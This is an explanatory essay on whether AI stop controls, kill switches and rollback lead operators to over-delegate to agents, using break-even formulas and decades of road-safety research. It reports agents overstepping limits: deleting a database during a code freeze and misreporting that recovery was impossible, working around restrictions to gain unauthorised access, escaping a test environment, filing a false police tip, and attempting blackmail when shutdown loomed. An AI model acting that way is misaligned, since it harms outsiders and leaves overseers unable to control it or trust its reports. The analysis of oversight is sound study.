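# Do shutdown controls and kill switches lead operators to over-delegate to AI agents?

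## Stop controls, delegation and the question of offsetting behaviour

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work and decides how much it may do without asking. Operators can usually halt a running agent with stop controls, which range from an interrupt key to a switch that shuts down every agent in the company. Often they can also use rollback to restore files, data or settings to their state before the agent acted. Both exist to limit harm, but they may also lead operators to delegate more, since someone who can easily undo a mistake has less reason to prevent it. Economists and psychologists have argued for fifty years, mostly about cars, over whether safety measures lose part of their benefit because people take less care, an effect called risk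 compensation or offsetting behaviour. There has been little debate so far about whether this happens with AI agents.

Delegation covers the amount and kind of work an operator gives an agent, and how far the agent proceeds without a human check. An operator who switches off approval prompts is delegating more, even when the task stays the same.

### One coding task, from request to rollback

A developer might ask Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to replace the login page of a web shop. The agent works from a terminal or code editor, where it reads the project's files, edits them and runs tests. Before it begins, it saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the code at the time of the request.

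In Manual mode, the agent pauses for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. This mode used to be the default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, acknowledges that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

So the developer may turn to auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Claude Code has several versions of this. One allows file edits inside the project and a few common file commands, including deletion. Another skips nearly every prompt. A third, auto mode, passes the approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic says this model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile content the agent has read. Auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on most individual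 and team plans from 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and later versions extended it further. A developer who changes no settings now typically starts with another model, rather than a human, checking the individual steps.

Half an hour in, the developer notices the agent rewriting payment code that nobody mentioned. Pressing Esc stops the agent mid-action and keeps the conversation, so the developer can redirect the agent. Pressing Esc twice opens a list of earlier requests, and the developer can restore the code, the conversation or both to any of those points.

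Anthropic says that rewinding does not restore files changed by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), or most changes made outside the session. The first gap is a problem with auto-approve, because under the file-edit setting the agent may delete a project file by shell command without asking, and rewinding will not recover it. The developer can recover the file from Git, the version-control system most programmers use, if they had saved it there.

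Some actions cannot be undone with any of these tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible tasks, and drafting the email as a reversible one. Stopping an agent can also make the user lose money. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and a full bank history, and a security monitor rightly ends the exchange, which protects the user's data but forfeits the deposit.

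### Controls an organisation may hold

An interrupt key lets one person stop the session they are watching, but organisations also have broader controls. Claude Code's administrators can switch off auto mode for everyone, and sessions already running leave it when the new setting arrives. An organisation can also pause all its agents at once or revoke an agent's credentials, the keys and passwords it uses to access other systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a combined legal and technical framework for agents, treats revocation as a "legal kill switch" in which withdrawing an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those its subagents hold. A copy of the agent started outside the scheme has no such credential to revoke, so the proposal relies on other systems refusing to interact with it.

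*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a graded response that starts by limiting how often an agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves a kill switch with no recovery for critical cases. For rollback, it points to Google Cloud's idea of "agent undo stacks", which bundle a series of actions so that an operator can reverse them together. The controls developers have built look more modest. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven had built in steps where a user must confirm or revise what the agent does, three had added timeouts that end overlong runs, and some had designed the agent's actions to be reversible.

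Backups matter most when the stop comes too late, and they help only if the agent could not reach them too. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include that case among 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They conclude that what a person can stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so two firms running the same model can differ greatly in what they are able to stop or undo.

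Having a stop control also does not ensure that anyone will use it. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop is an institutional practice that requires someone with the authority to halt the system, evidence to justify halting it, and a point of access that actually reaches it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took four more days to identify them as its own. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Because the sample includes only incidents of harm, it cannot show how often stop controls succeed in general, but it suggests caution about assuming that a kill switch that exists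 on paper will be pressed in time. If operators delegate according to the control they believe they have, a switch that seldom works could lead them to take more risk while doing little to reduce the harm.

### More delegation, over-delegation and four possible outcomes

Testing whether a given control leads to over-delegation means comparing how the same operator, with the same agent and the same work, delegates with and without it. The first question is whether having the control causes the operator to delegate more work, or riskier work. If it does, the second is whether the extra delegation causes as much harm as the control prevents. Showing that operators delegate more would not answer the second question. No study has yet measured either effect for AI agents.

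Suppose a team's agents do 100 euros of damage in an average month, and a rollback system would prevent 60 euros of it if everyone kept working as before.

- With no offset, people do go on as before, and the damage falls to 40.
- With a partial offset, extra delegation puts some damage back. At 60 euros a month the team has lost a third of the benefit, which makes the offset share 33%.
- With a full offset, the damage returns to 100. The offset share is 100%, and the control has bought no safety at all.
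- With net harm, the damage passes 100. At 120 euros the offset share is 133%, and the team would have suffered less damage without the control.

How much extra delegation it takes to get from one outcome to the next depends on how much of the damage the control catches.

These figures are limited because they count only damage, and the control is often meant to let people do more. Companies that sell coding agents say this openly. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* presents checkpoints as a way to take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", and Anthropic's user guide suggests telling the agent to "try something risky" and rewinding if it fails. *Never lose your way*, a post about Amazon's coding agent Kiro, recommends handing over more complex tasks because there is a safety net. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* goes further and advises customers to use auto-approve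 "more confidently, knowing you can always roll back". This marketing and advice is evidence of what the sellers intend, but it doesn't show whether customers follow it. Still, it would be odd to count every extra task as a failure, since the product is meant to let people delegate more.

Much of the dispute began with Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. The economist David Henderson made the same objection to that study on Econlib, arguing that a count of deaths leaves out the time people save if a safer car lets them drive faster.

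Over-delegation is narrower than increased delegation. It means delegating work whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, counting everyone affected. A developer who has the agent try three designs for the login page on a copy of the code, and throws two away, has delegated more and lost very little. If the same developer lets the agent alter the live table of customer accounts because rewinding is always possible, the customers face a risk that rewinding does not remove.

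The size of the offset is therefore an unreliable sign of over-delegation. A team whose damage has risen back to 100 euros a month may be getting thousands of euros' worth of extra work in return. If no outsider pays for the damage, that looks like a sensible trade, although anyone who bought the control to cut damage has not achieved that aim. A small offset, on the other hand, can hide one reckless task among hundreds of harmless ones. Some operators were also over-delegating before they had any stop control.

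### Four explanations and what each predicts

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes people safer or makes them feel safer. A developer who discovers the rewind menu and switches off the prompts for file edits is compensating. People should also take less risk when a safeguard is removed, as Henderson did on a family drive when his young daughter asked to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. This is only one anecdote, but removing a safeguard is a useful test of the theory.

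Risk homeostasis, which Gerald Wilde set out in 1982, is the much stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a fixed target level. If a company tolerates about one agent-caused outage a quarter and installing a kill switch makes outages rarer, then under this theory managers would widen the agents' permissions until outages returned to the old rate. Only a change in what the managers will tolerate would lower that rate permanently.

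Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Wang and colleagues describe another incident, from 2025, in which Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost service had never dealt with the agent. Nothing suggests that a stop control led anyone to take more risk in this case, but the case shows how one could, because rollback lets a company restore its service without undoing the outage its customers have already had.

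Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into the permission prompts shown to paid testers. The testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless, but the decline within a session is consistent with complacency.

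People sometimes conflate these last two. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators described this as automation complacency. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a NASA paper that Morris, Maddalon and Miner call speculative, instead says that the driver had shifted the risk to the car, and counts this as a second type of moral hazard. That seems to stretch the term, because a car cannot bear a loss, and it was the pedestrian who bore this one. The distinction matters because the two predict different effects when a stop control is added or removed.

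| Explanation | Operator gains a stop control | Operator loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Delegation grows, by an amount the theory leaves open | Delegation shrinks and checks return |
| Risk homeostasis | Delegation grows until risk is back at its target, a full offset | Delegation shrinks until risk is back at the same target |
| Moral hazard | Delegation grows if the control spares the operator a loss and leaves others exposed | Delegation shrinks if that loss lands on the operator again |
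| Automation complacency | Delegation stays the same, but a control that needs a watchful human does less and less as attention fades | Attention stays as poor as before, and harm rises by whatever the operator still caught |

The case of a hobbyist working alone on a private project would separate two of the rows, moral hazard and risk compensation. The hobbyist bears all the losses, so moral hazard predicts no change when a rewind function is added, while risk compensation predicts bolder requests. Complacency is harder to detect from the outside, because an approval that somebody clicks without reading still appears in the logs as a human check. A firm that measured only how much work it gave its agents and how many approvals it required would not notice its stop control losing value.

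## What a stop control saves, and how much extra delegation would cancel it

How much extra delegation it takes to cancel a control depends on the share of harm the control prevents, s. Exposure is the expected harm from delegated work before any stop or rollback, and s is the fraction of it that the control removes if people keep working as before. For example, a rollback system that would cut a team's monthly damage from 100 euros to 40 has an s of 0.6. A firm can't find its s on a product page, because s depends on the firm's work and on who is watching as much as on the switch.

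### What a stop can still save

A stop prevents only the harm that would have happened after it takes effect. Suppose an agent has misread its instructions and will run for an hour unless someone stops it. If it does damage at a steady rate, say by sending out wrong invoices, a stop after fifteen minutes prevents three quarters of the damage. If the rate of damage doubles every ten minutes, a stop after fifteen minutes prevents about 97% of it, and a stop after fifty minutes prevents only about half. If the agent's first command deletes the customer database, a stop a second later doesn't prevent the loss.

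Some evidence suggests that agents' mistakes come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) labelled errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. On held-back sessions, a statistical model that took account of earlier errors in the same session predicted when errors would occur better than one that did not. The same held for a second set of records, with 9,017 agent decisions and 270 failures. The labels are provisional and the held-back coding sessions contained only 52 errors, so this is weak support for the idea that one mistake causes the next. If mistakes do build on each other, a stop at any given moment prevents a larger share of the loss than it would if mistakes came at a steady rate, but each extra minute of delay also adds more loss than the one before. Yan and colleagues also note that slow detection can let errors pile up before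 a human takes over, although their model assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly.

Detection can be slow. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model made up a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until the company told them in October. They then found it in their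 records, marked as spam.

A switch that could have halted the test in July was useless by September, because the run had long since ended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair here, but the tip didn't reach investigators because it was marked as spam, and none of Anthropic's controls played a part in that. If a detective had read the tip and questioned someone because of it, deleting the record would not have undone the interview.

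Another incident, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August. It is one of four cases covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found the other three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case was found only after staff had begun assembling records for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Most operators will never search on that scale. An operator who calculates s from the incidents it knows about will tend to overestimate it, because the calculation leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and so nobody stopped.

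### Whether the control reaches the damage

Even promptly stopping an agent may not stop harm it has already set in motion. In one of those break-ins, a model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Halting the model after the upload would not have kept those systems from running the malware.

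Agents that pass work to other agents raise a related problem. Bhatia and Neuman point out that some digital permissions work without any check against a central server. This makes them convenient, but it also makes it hard to notify every branch of a chain of agents at once when someone withdraws the permission. Until the message arrives, a subagent several steps down may go on working for a parent that has already stopped. The company could add an online check, but it would lose some of the convenience.

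An agent may also find a way around a control that covers only one route. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot finish its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case that Bot Mutiny recounts, Claude Mythos 5 used valid access tokens from the configuration file of a local government's online property map to query the underlying server directly, so blocking the map would not have blocked access to the server. Models also do not always comply with shutdown. In simulated tests in 2025 that The Jerusalem Post describes, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail when its continued operation seemed threatened. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

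These weaknesses multiply. Suppose that someone notices 80% of incidents while they are still running, that 60% of the loss is on average still to come at that point, that the switch reaches 90% of the systems involved, and that it works 95% of the time. None of these invented figures looks alarming alone, but together they give an s of about 0.41, which means the switch prevents well under half of the harm. If the firm also has a rollback system that repairs half of the remaining harm, s rises to about 0.7.

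### What rollback can undo, and whether anyone has tried it

In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent had finished deleting the production database before its user, the founder Jason Lemkin, knew about it, so recovery depended on rollback. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried rollback anyway, and wrote in a 19 July post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that Replit had been wrong "and the rollback did work". The software writer Vanlightly gives the same account. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may be a loose description of the rollback, but Lemkin's own account seems more reliable.

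The control worked, but its owner almost didn't use it. He had asked the agent that caused the damage whether rollback would work, and that agent had already fabricated data and test results, as Yan and colleagues note. He could have found out without the agent by running a trial restore a week earlier. The Stack quotes a description of rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", including database changes, but a worried customer could not have learned much from this about a live database. Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation is probably the most important, because it reduces the exposure of live data and does not rely on anyone reacting in time.

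Rollback works best on records that stay inside one system. According to Bhatia and Neuman, a system can cleanly reverse a pending charge or a database entry, but no protocol can reverse a market price that competitors have already reacted to. Some actions fall between these extremes because they cannot be undone but can be compensated for, such as a purchase that the buyer can return. The standard software engineering technique for such actions is a saga, which pairs each step of a process with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. For example, a travel-booking agent that reserves a hotel and then finds no flight would cancel the hotel, but the customer would still lose any cancellation fee.

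Sagas can fail when work passes from one company to another, because the list of compensating steps usually sits in the first agent's plan. The second company's agent never sees that plan and receives only a permission to act. Bhatia and Neuman therefore propose writing the remedy into the permission, so that an agent authorized to spend money also has instructions for getting it back. They admit that legal responsibility for carrying out the remedy is unsettled.

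Restoring a system and letting the agent try again has its own risks. If the agent had already sent a request to an outside supplier, it may word the second request slightly differently, and the supplier's system may fail to recognise the repeat and ship the order twice. A full restore also erases good work done after the snapshot. A shop that restores last night's database loses this morning's orders along with the agent's mistake, and the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more work is lost.

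### The break-even point

Now suppose that operators respond to a control by delegating more, so that the exposure grows by a factor R. Harm was 100 before the control arrived. With the control and no change in behaviour it would be 100 × (1 − s). With the change in behaviour it is

100 × (1 − s) × R.

The control has bought no safety once this is back at 100, which happens when R = 1/(1 − s). That is the break-even point. The offset share follows from the same quantities. The control promised to remove s of the original harm, and the extra exposure has put back (1 − s)(R − 1) of it. Dividing the second by the first gives

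offset share = (1 − s)(R − 1)/s.

For the team with the rollback system, s is 0.6 and the break-even point is 2.5. If its exposure grows by half, harm is 60 and the offset share is 33%.

| Share of harm prevented (s) | Break-even growth in exposure (R) | Harm if exposure doubles (was 100) | Offset share if exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 160 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 11% |

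A 25% increase in exposure cancels the benefit of a weak control with s at 0.2, and a team could reach that in a month without anyone deciding to take more risk. If s is 0.9, exposure has to grow tenfold. Offsetting is therefore most worrying for controls that reassure operators but do little, such as a stop button for an agent that finishes its work before anyone looks.

R measures exposure, which can grow much less or much more than the number of tasks. Suppose a firm delegates 100 tasks a week, each with an expected harm of one euro. If it adds another 100 tasks with an expected harm of ten cents each, the number of tasks doubles, but R is only 1.1. If it instead adds ten tasks with an expected harm of ten euros each, the number of tasks rises by 10%, and R is 2.

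Dropping a check also raises R. Suppose that approval prompts had been preventing 30% of the harm, and that the team turns them off once it has a rewind function. Exposure grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the rewind function prevents half of the harm, harm still falls from 100 to about 71. If it prevents only a fifth, harm rises to about 114, and the team would have done better to keep the prompts and not use rewind.

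The formula holds s fixed while R grows, but in practice s may fall as R rises. A person who can watch one agent and stop it in time will miss more when watching ten. If doubling the exposure lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3, harm rises to 140, not the 100 shown in the table. The formula therefore needs the value of s that will hold after delegation has grown, which is harder to estimate than the present value.

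### When part of the harm is irreversible

A single figure for s also doesn't show which kind of harm is left. Suppose that 80 of the 100 euros of expected harm come from reversible actions and 20 from irreversible ones, and that rollback removes 90% of the reversible harm and none of the irreversible harm. If nobody changes their behaviour, 8 euros of reversible harm and all 20 euros of irreversible harm remain, for a total of 28. The overall s is 0.72, and the break-even point is 100/28, or about 3.6.

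If exposure to both reversible and irreversible harm doubles, total harm is 16 + 40 = 56. That is still down from 100, and the offset share is 39%. But irreversible harm has doubled from 20 to 40, so the people who suffer it are worse off than before the firm installed rollback, even though a monthly damage total would show an improvement.

The effect on harm depends on which work the firm delegates more of. If it doubles only the reversible work, total harm is 36, irreversible harm stays at 20 and the offset share is 11%. A well-informed operator would do this, since rollback has made only that work safer. If the firm doubles only the irreversible work, total harm is 48. That would be a strange response to a rollback system, but it could happen by accident, for example when someone switches off approval prompts for a whole session and so removes them for emails as well as file edits.

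Irreversible actions may be a small part of what agents do. In this example, they account for only a fifth of the expected harm, but 71% of the harm that remains once rollback is in place. Improving rollback further would bring little benefit, because even a perfect system would leave 20 euros of harm. This limits s to at most 0.8 and the break-even point to at most 5.

### The cost of overrating a control

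Operators decide how much to delegate based on how well they believe the control works. An operator who follows risk homeostasis exactly delegates more until the risk feels the same as before. If that operator believes s is 0.9, exposure grows tenfold. If s is really 0.5, half of the potential harm still occurs, so the total is 100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500, five times the harm without the control.

In general, such an operator multiplies the original harm by (1 − true s)/(1 − believed s). When believed s is close to 1, even a small overestimate can greatly increase the harm. Believing 0.99 when the true value is 0.9, for example, results in ten times the original harm. This makes Salesforce's advice to use auto-approve more confidently because "you can always roll back" worrying, since "always", taken literally, means that s is 1, and at that value the formula sets no limit on delegation.

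Few people are likely to behave this strictly, but a weaker response can also cancel the benefit. If the true s is 0.5, more than doubling exposure leaves the operator worse off than before, so someone who believes they have a tenfold margin does net harm even if they use only a third of it.

Anthropic's security tests come close to a real example, though the control was isolation rather than a stop. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. Leaving those safeguards off is standard in such tests, so nothing suggests that trust in the isolation led anyone to take more risk than usual, but the practice is reasonable only if the isolation holds.

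Underestimating s does less harm. An operator who believes that s is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 doubles the exposure, and the resulting harm is 20. The operator also misses the chance to delegate more work safely. An operator who is unsure should lean towards the lower figure, and the formula gives some idea how far. If 0.9 and 0.5 seem equally likely, the average share of harm that gets through is 0.3, so the break-even point is about 3.3. Averaging the two break-even points, 10 and 2, would give 6, which overstates how much the operator can delegate before cancelling the control's benefit.

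### How far delegation might actually grow

The break-even point is the growth in exposure that would cancel a control's benefit, but it doesn't predict whether operators would increase their exposure that much. One way to approach that question is to count the risk of harm as part of the cost of delegating. Suppose each unit of delegated work costs the operator k in fees and checking time, plus an expected loss of h. A control that prevents a share s of that loss lowers the cost per unit from k + h to k + h(1 − s).

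How strongly people respond to a lower cost is what economists call elasticity, written here as e. With an elasticity of 1, delegation grows in the same proportion as the cost shrinks, so halving the cost doubles the work. With an elasticity of 0 it does not grow at all. Assuming that the new work is as risky as the old, exposure grows by

R = [(k + h)/(k + h(1 − s))]^e.

If k is zero and e is 1, this reduces to R = 1/(1 − s), which is the break-even point. The offset is then complete for any s, because danger was the only thing holding the operator back, and the operator increases exposure until harm returns to its original level. With an elasticity of 2 and an s of 0.5, exposure would quadruple and harm would double.

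The result changes a great deal when delegation has other costs. Let k be 4, h be 1, s be 0.5 and e be 1. The control halves the expected loss per unit, but the total cost of a unit falls only from 5 to 4.5. Delegation grows by 11%, the offset share is also 11%, and harm drops from 100 to about 56. The elasticity would have to be around 6.6 to cancel the control's benefit, which would be an extraordinarily large response to a small saving.

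When e is 1, the offset share simplifies to h(1 − s)/(k + h(1 − s)), which is expected loss as a share of the operator's remaining cost. This gives a rough test that needs little data. If a team doesn't hand over more work because of the model's price and the hours spent writing instructions and reading results, extra delegation will probably offset little of what a stop control saves. If the team has the budget and the time but holds back because it fears an accident, extra delegation will probably offset a lot of the saving. Expected loss here includes only what the operator takes into account, which may leave out losses that fall on other people.

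For the same reason, a false belief about the control can do less harm than the earlier calculation suggests. Let k stay at 4, h at 1 and e at 1, and suppose the operator believes that s is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The cost of a unit seems to fall from 5 to 4.1, so delegation grows by about 22%. Harm comes to 61, which is still lower than it would be without the control. Overrating a control does the most damage where fear of loss was the main limit on delegation.

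A stop control may also lead people to check less, which lowers k because k includes checking. If having rollback persuades the earlier operator, who accurately believes that s is 0.5, to stop reviewing each step, k might fall from 4 to 2. The cost of a unit would then fall from 5 to 2.5. Delegation would double and the offset would be complete, even before counting the mistakes that the reviews used to catch. This seems the most plausible way for a stop control to cause a large offset, because dropping the reviews saves time from the first day, even for an operator who thinks little about risk.

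Bhatia and Neuman describe a version of this among developers. If recovery is easy, a developer may show users fewer confirmation prompts, let agents act when they are less certain what the user wants, and rely on the undo system to correct wrong guesses. They call this moral hazard because others bear the consequences of the failures, but they present it only as a hypothesis.

Nobody has estimated the elasticity, and it probably differs between operators. A firm with many jobs waiting could delegate much more in response to a small saving, while a hobbyist with one project has little more to delegate.

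### When one failure could end everything

The cost model treats harm as an expense that operators can add up month by month. This works for wrong invoices and broken web pages, but some failures would ruin the operator. Another model, from discussions of catastrophic risk from AI, covers those failures. It describes an AI laboratory choosing how capable a system to release, and the same mathematics applies to a firm that could lose everything through its agents.

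Let C be what the firm gains from delegating, S the strength of its safety measures, and b the value the firm keeps if it delegates nothing. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), which falls as the firm delegates more and rises as safety improves. A catastrophe leaves the firm with nothing, so its expected payoff is

exp(−C/S) × (C + b).

The firm does best by choosing C = S − b, or by delegating nothing if S is smaller than b. When b is zero, C equals S, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), about 37%, however good the safety measures are, because the firm responds to every improvement by delegating more. The cost model gives the same complete offset when k is zero and e is 1, because there too danger is the only restraint on delegation.

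When the firm has something to lose, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose b is 1. If S is 1, delegation is not worth the risk, so the firm delegates nothing and is certain to survive. If S is 2, it delegates a little and survives with a probability of 61%. If S is 10, it delegates far more, and the probability falls to 41%. Each of these increases in S makes any given amount of delegation safer, but the firm delegates so much more that its overall risk rises.

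Overconfidence makes this worse. If b is zero and the firm believes its safety measures are twice as strong as they are, it delegates twice as much as it should, and its chance of survival drops from 37% to about 14%.

These results assume that the firm can always gain by delegating more, but a real firm has a limited amount of work to hand over. If b stays at 1 and C cannot go above 3, the firm reaches that limit when S is 4, with a 47% chance of survival. Beyond that point, better safety cannot lead to more delegation, and the chance of survival rises to 74% at an S of 10 and 90% at an S of 30. So safety measures raise the risk at first, because the firm responds by delegating more, and then lower it once the firm is delegating all it can.

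One objection to applying this model to AI developers is that they may have little safety-motivated restraint to give up. The objection applies to some operators more than others. A team that already lets agents write all its code can delegate little more in response to a better rewind function. But a bank that keeps agents away from payments because a mistake would be ruinous could start letting them handle payments if it had a convincing kill switch.

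The cost model is probably the better guide for everyday deployments, because the catastrophe model leaves out fees and checking and so exaggerates the offset. The catastrophe model is more useful when operators are deciding whether to start using agents in an area where they had been too afraid to use them. The old exposure there was zero, so no factor R can describe the change.

Neither model includes time. People take a while to learn what a new control can do and to build habits around it, so at first the control delivers close to its full benefit. A firm that measures the damage one month after installing rollback may find no offset, even if a large one develops later.

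## Cars and roads: fifty years of dispute over offsetting

Researchers have looked for this kind of adjustment longest in road safety. If drivers respond to a new safety device by going faster or following more closely, exposure grows by a factor of R, and the break-even calculation is the same as for a rollback system.

The suspicion that drivers offset safety improvements is older than seat-belt rules. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, quotes a passage from the late 1930s about better brakes. According to the passage, drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before, so better brakes alone do not improve safety.

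### Peltzman's estimate

In the second half of the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels in new cars. To measure the effect of these rules, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without them. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from the years before regulation, relating them to income, drinking, the share of young drivers and other factors, and then used the model to predict death rates for the regulated years. If fewer people died than the model predicted, the difference would be the benefit of the rules.

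Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without the safety devices. But the result Peltzman stated most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

Putting the 20% into the earlier formula makes a complete offset easier to believe. That figure means the devices prevent a sixth of deaths, so s is about 0.17. The break-even point is therefore 1.2, which means drivers needed to become only a fifth more dangerous to cancel the benefit.

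Offsetting can also shift deaths from people the devices protect to people they don't. Suppose that 100 people a year would die without the devices, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. If nobody drives differently, the devices save about 17 of the people in cars and none of the pedestrians. If driving then becomes 20% more dangerous for everyone, 76 people die in cars and 24 on foot. The total is back at 100, but more of the dead are pedestrians. Peltzman reported a similar pattern, with fewer deaths among car occupants, more among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and more accidents that killed nobody.

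Later researchers have relied heavily on this idea. A seat belt cannot protect a cyclist, so if more cyclists die when drivers buckle up, the drivers have probably changed how they drive.

### Why the choice of model mattered

Peltzman's method depends on the predicted number of deaths, and small errors in the trend change that number a great deal. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall in the US death rate between 1920 and 2010 at 3% a year. At that pace, a rate of 100 would fall to 81 in seven years with no new rules, while at 2% a year it would fall to 87. If the devices cut deaths by a sixth, they should save 13 or 14 out of 81, so an error of one percentage point in the trend shifts the prediction by nearly half of the effect that Peltzman was looking for.

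Critics soon challenged Peltzman's model. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, Joksch reconstructed the equations, found them unstable and called some of the variables arbitrary. Peltzman's comparison of different places also disagreed with his trend analysis on important factors. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman grouped the death rates. Motorcyclists were counted among people outside cars, for example, so deaths in that group would rise if more people rode motorcycles, even if car drivers were no less careful. After Robertson adjusted for this and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving.

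Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to the leading model that showed no benefit from safety standards altered its results considerably. They estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

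Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in the national figures, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. This seems the most believable reading of the early evidence, although their data share a weakness with Peltzman's. A national series has only one observation a year, so a model with half a dozen influences has very little data from which to estimate the effect of each.

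Peltzman's result could also arise without any change in driver behaviour. Peltzman argued in a later lecture, *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), that unregulated progress often delivers the benefits a rule was meant to bring, only more slowly. If carmakers would have fitted better equipment anyway, deaths after the rules would roughly follow the old trend, and a researcher could mistake this for an offset. *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the companion version of the 1975 study, described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", a much weaker claim than the one about the death rate.

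Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still holds that any regulation will provoke some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only its size in particular cases. This somewhat understates the disagreement, since Robertson and Garbacz found almost no offsetting. He also says he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

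### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which gave economists a better comparison. New York's took effect in December 1984, and by the late 1990s every state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) combined these dates with roadside counts of belt use from 1983 to 1997.

In a simple comparison across states, more people die where more people wear seat belts, even inside cars, probably because people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Comparing each state with itself over time removes part of this bias. To remove more, Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use caused by belt laws, assuming that a law affects deaths only by getting people to wear belts.

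| Comparison by Cohen and Einav | Change in occupant deaths when belt use rises 1% | Change in deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Across states | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Within each state over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Within each state, using only changes due to the laws | −0.13% | −0.04%, not distinguishable from zero |

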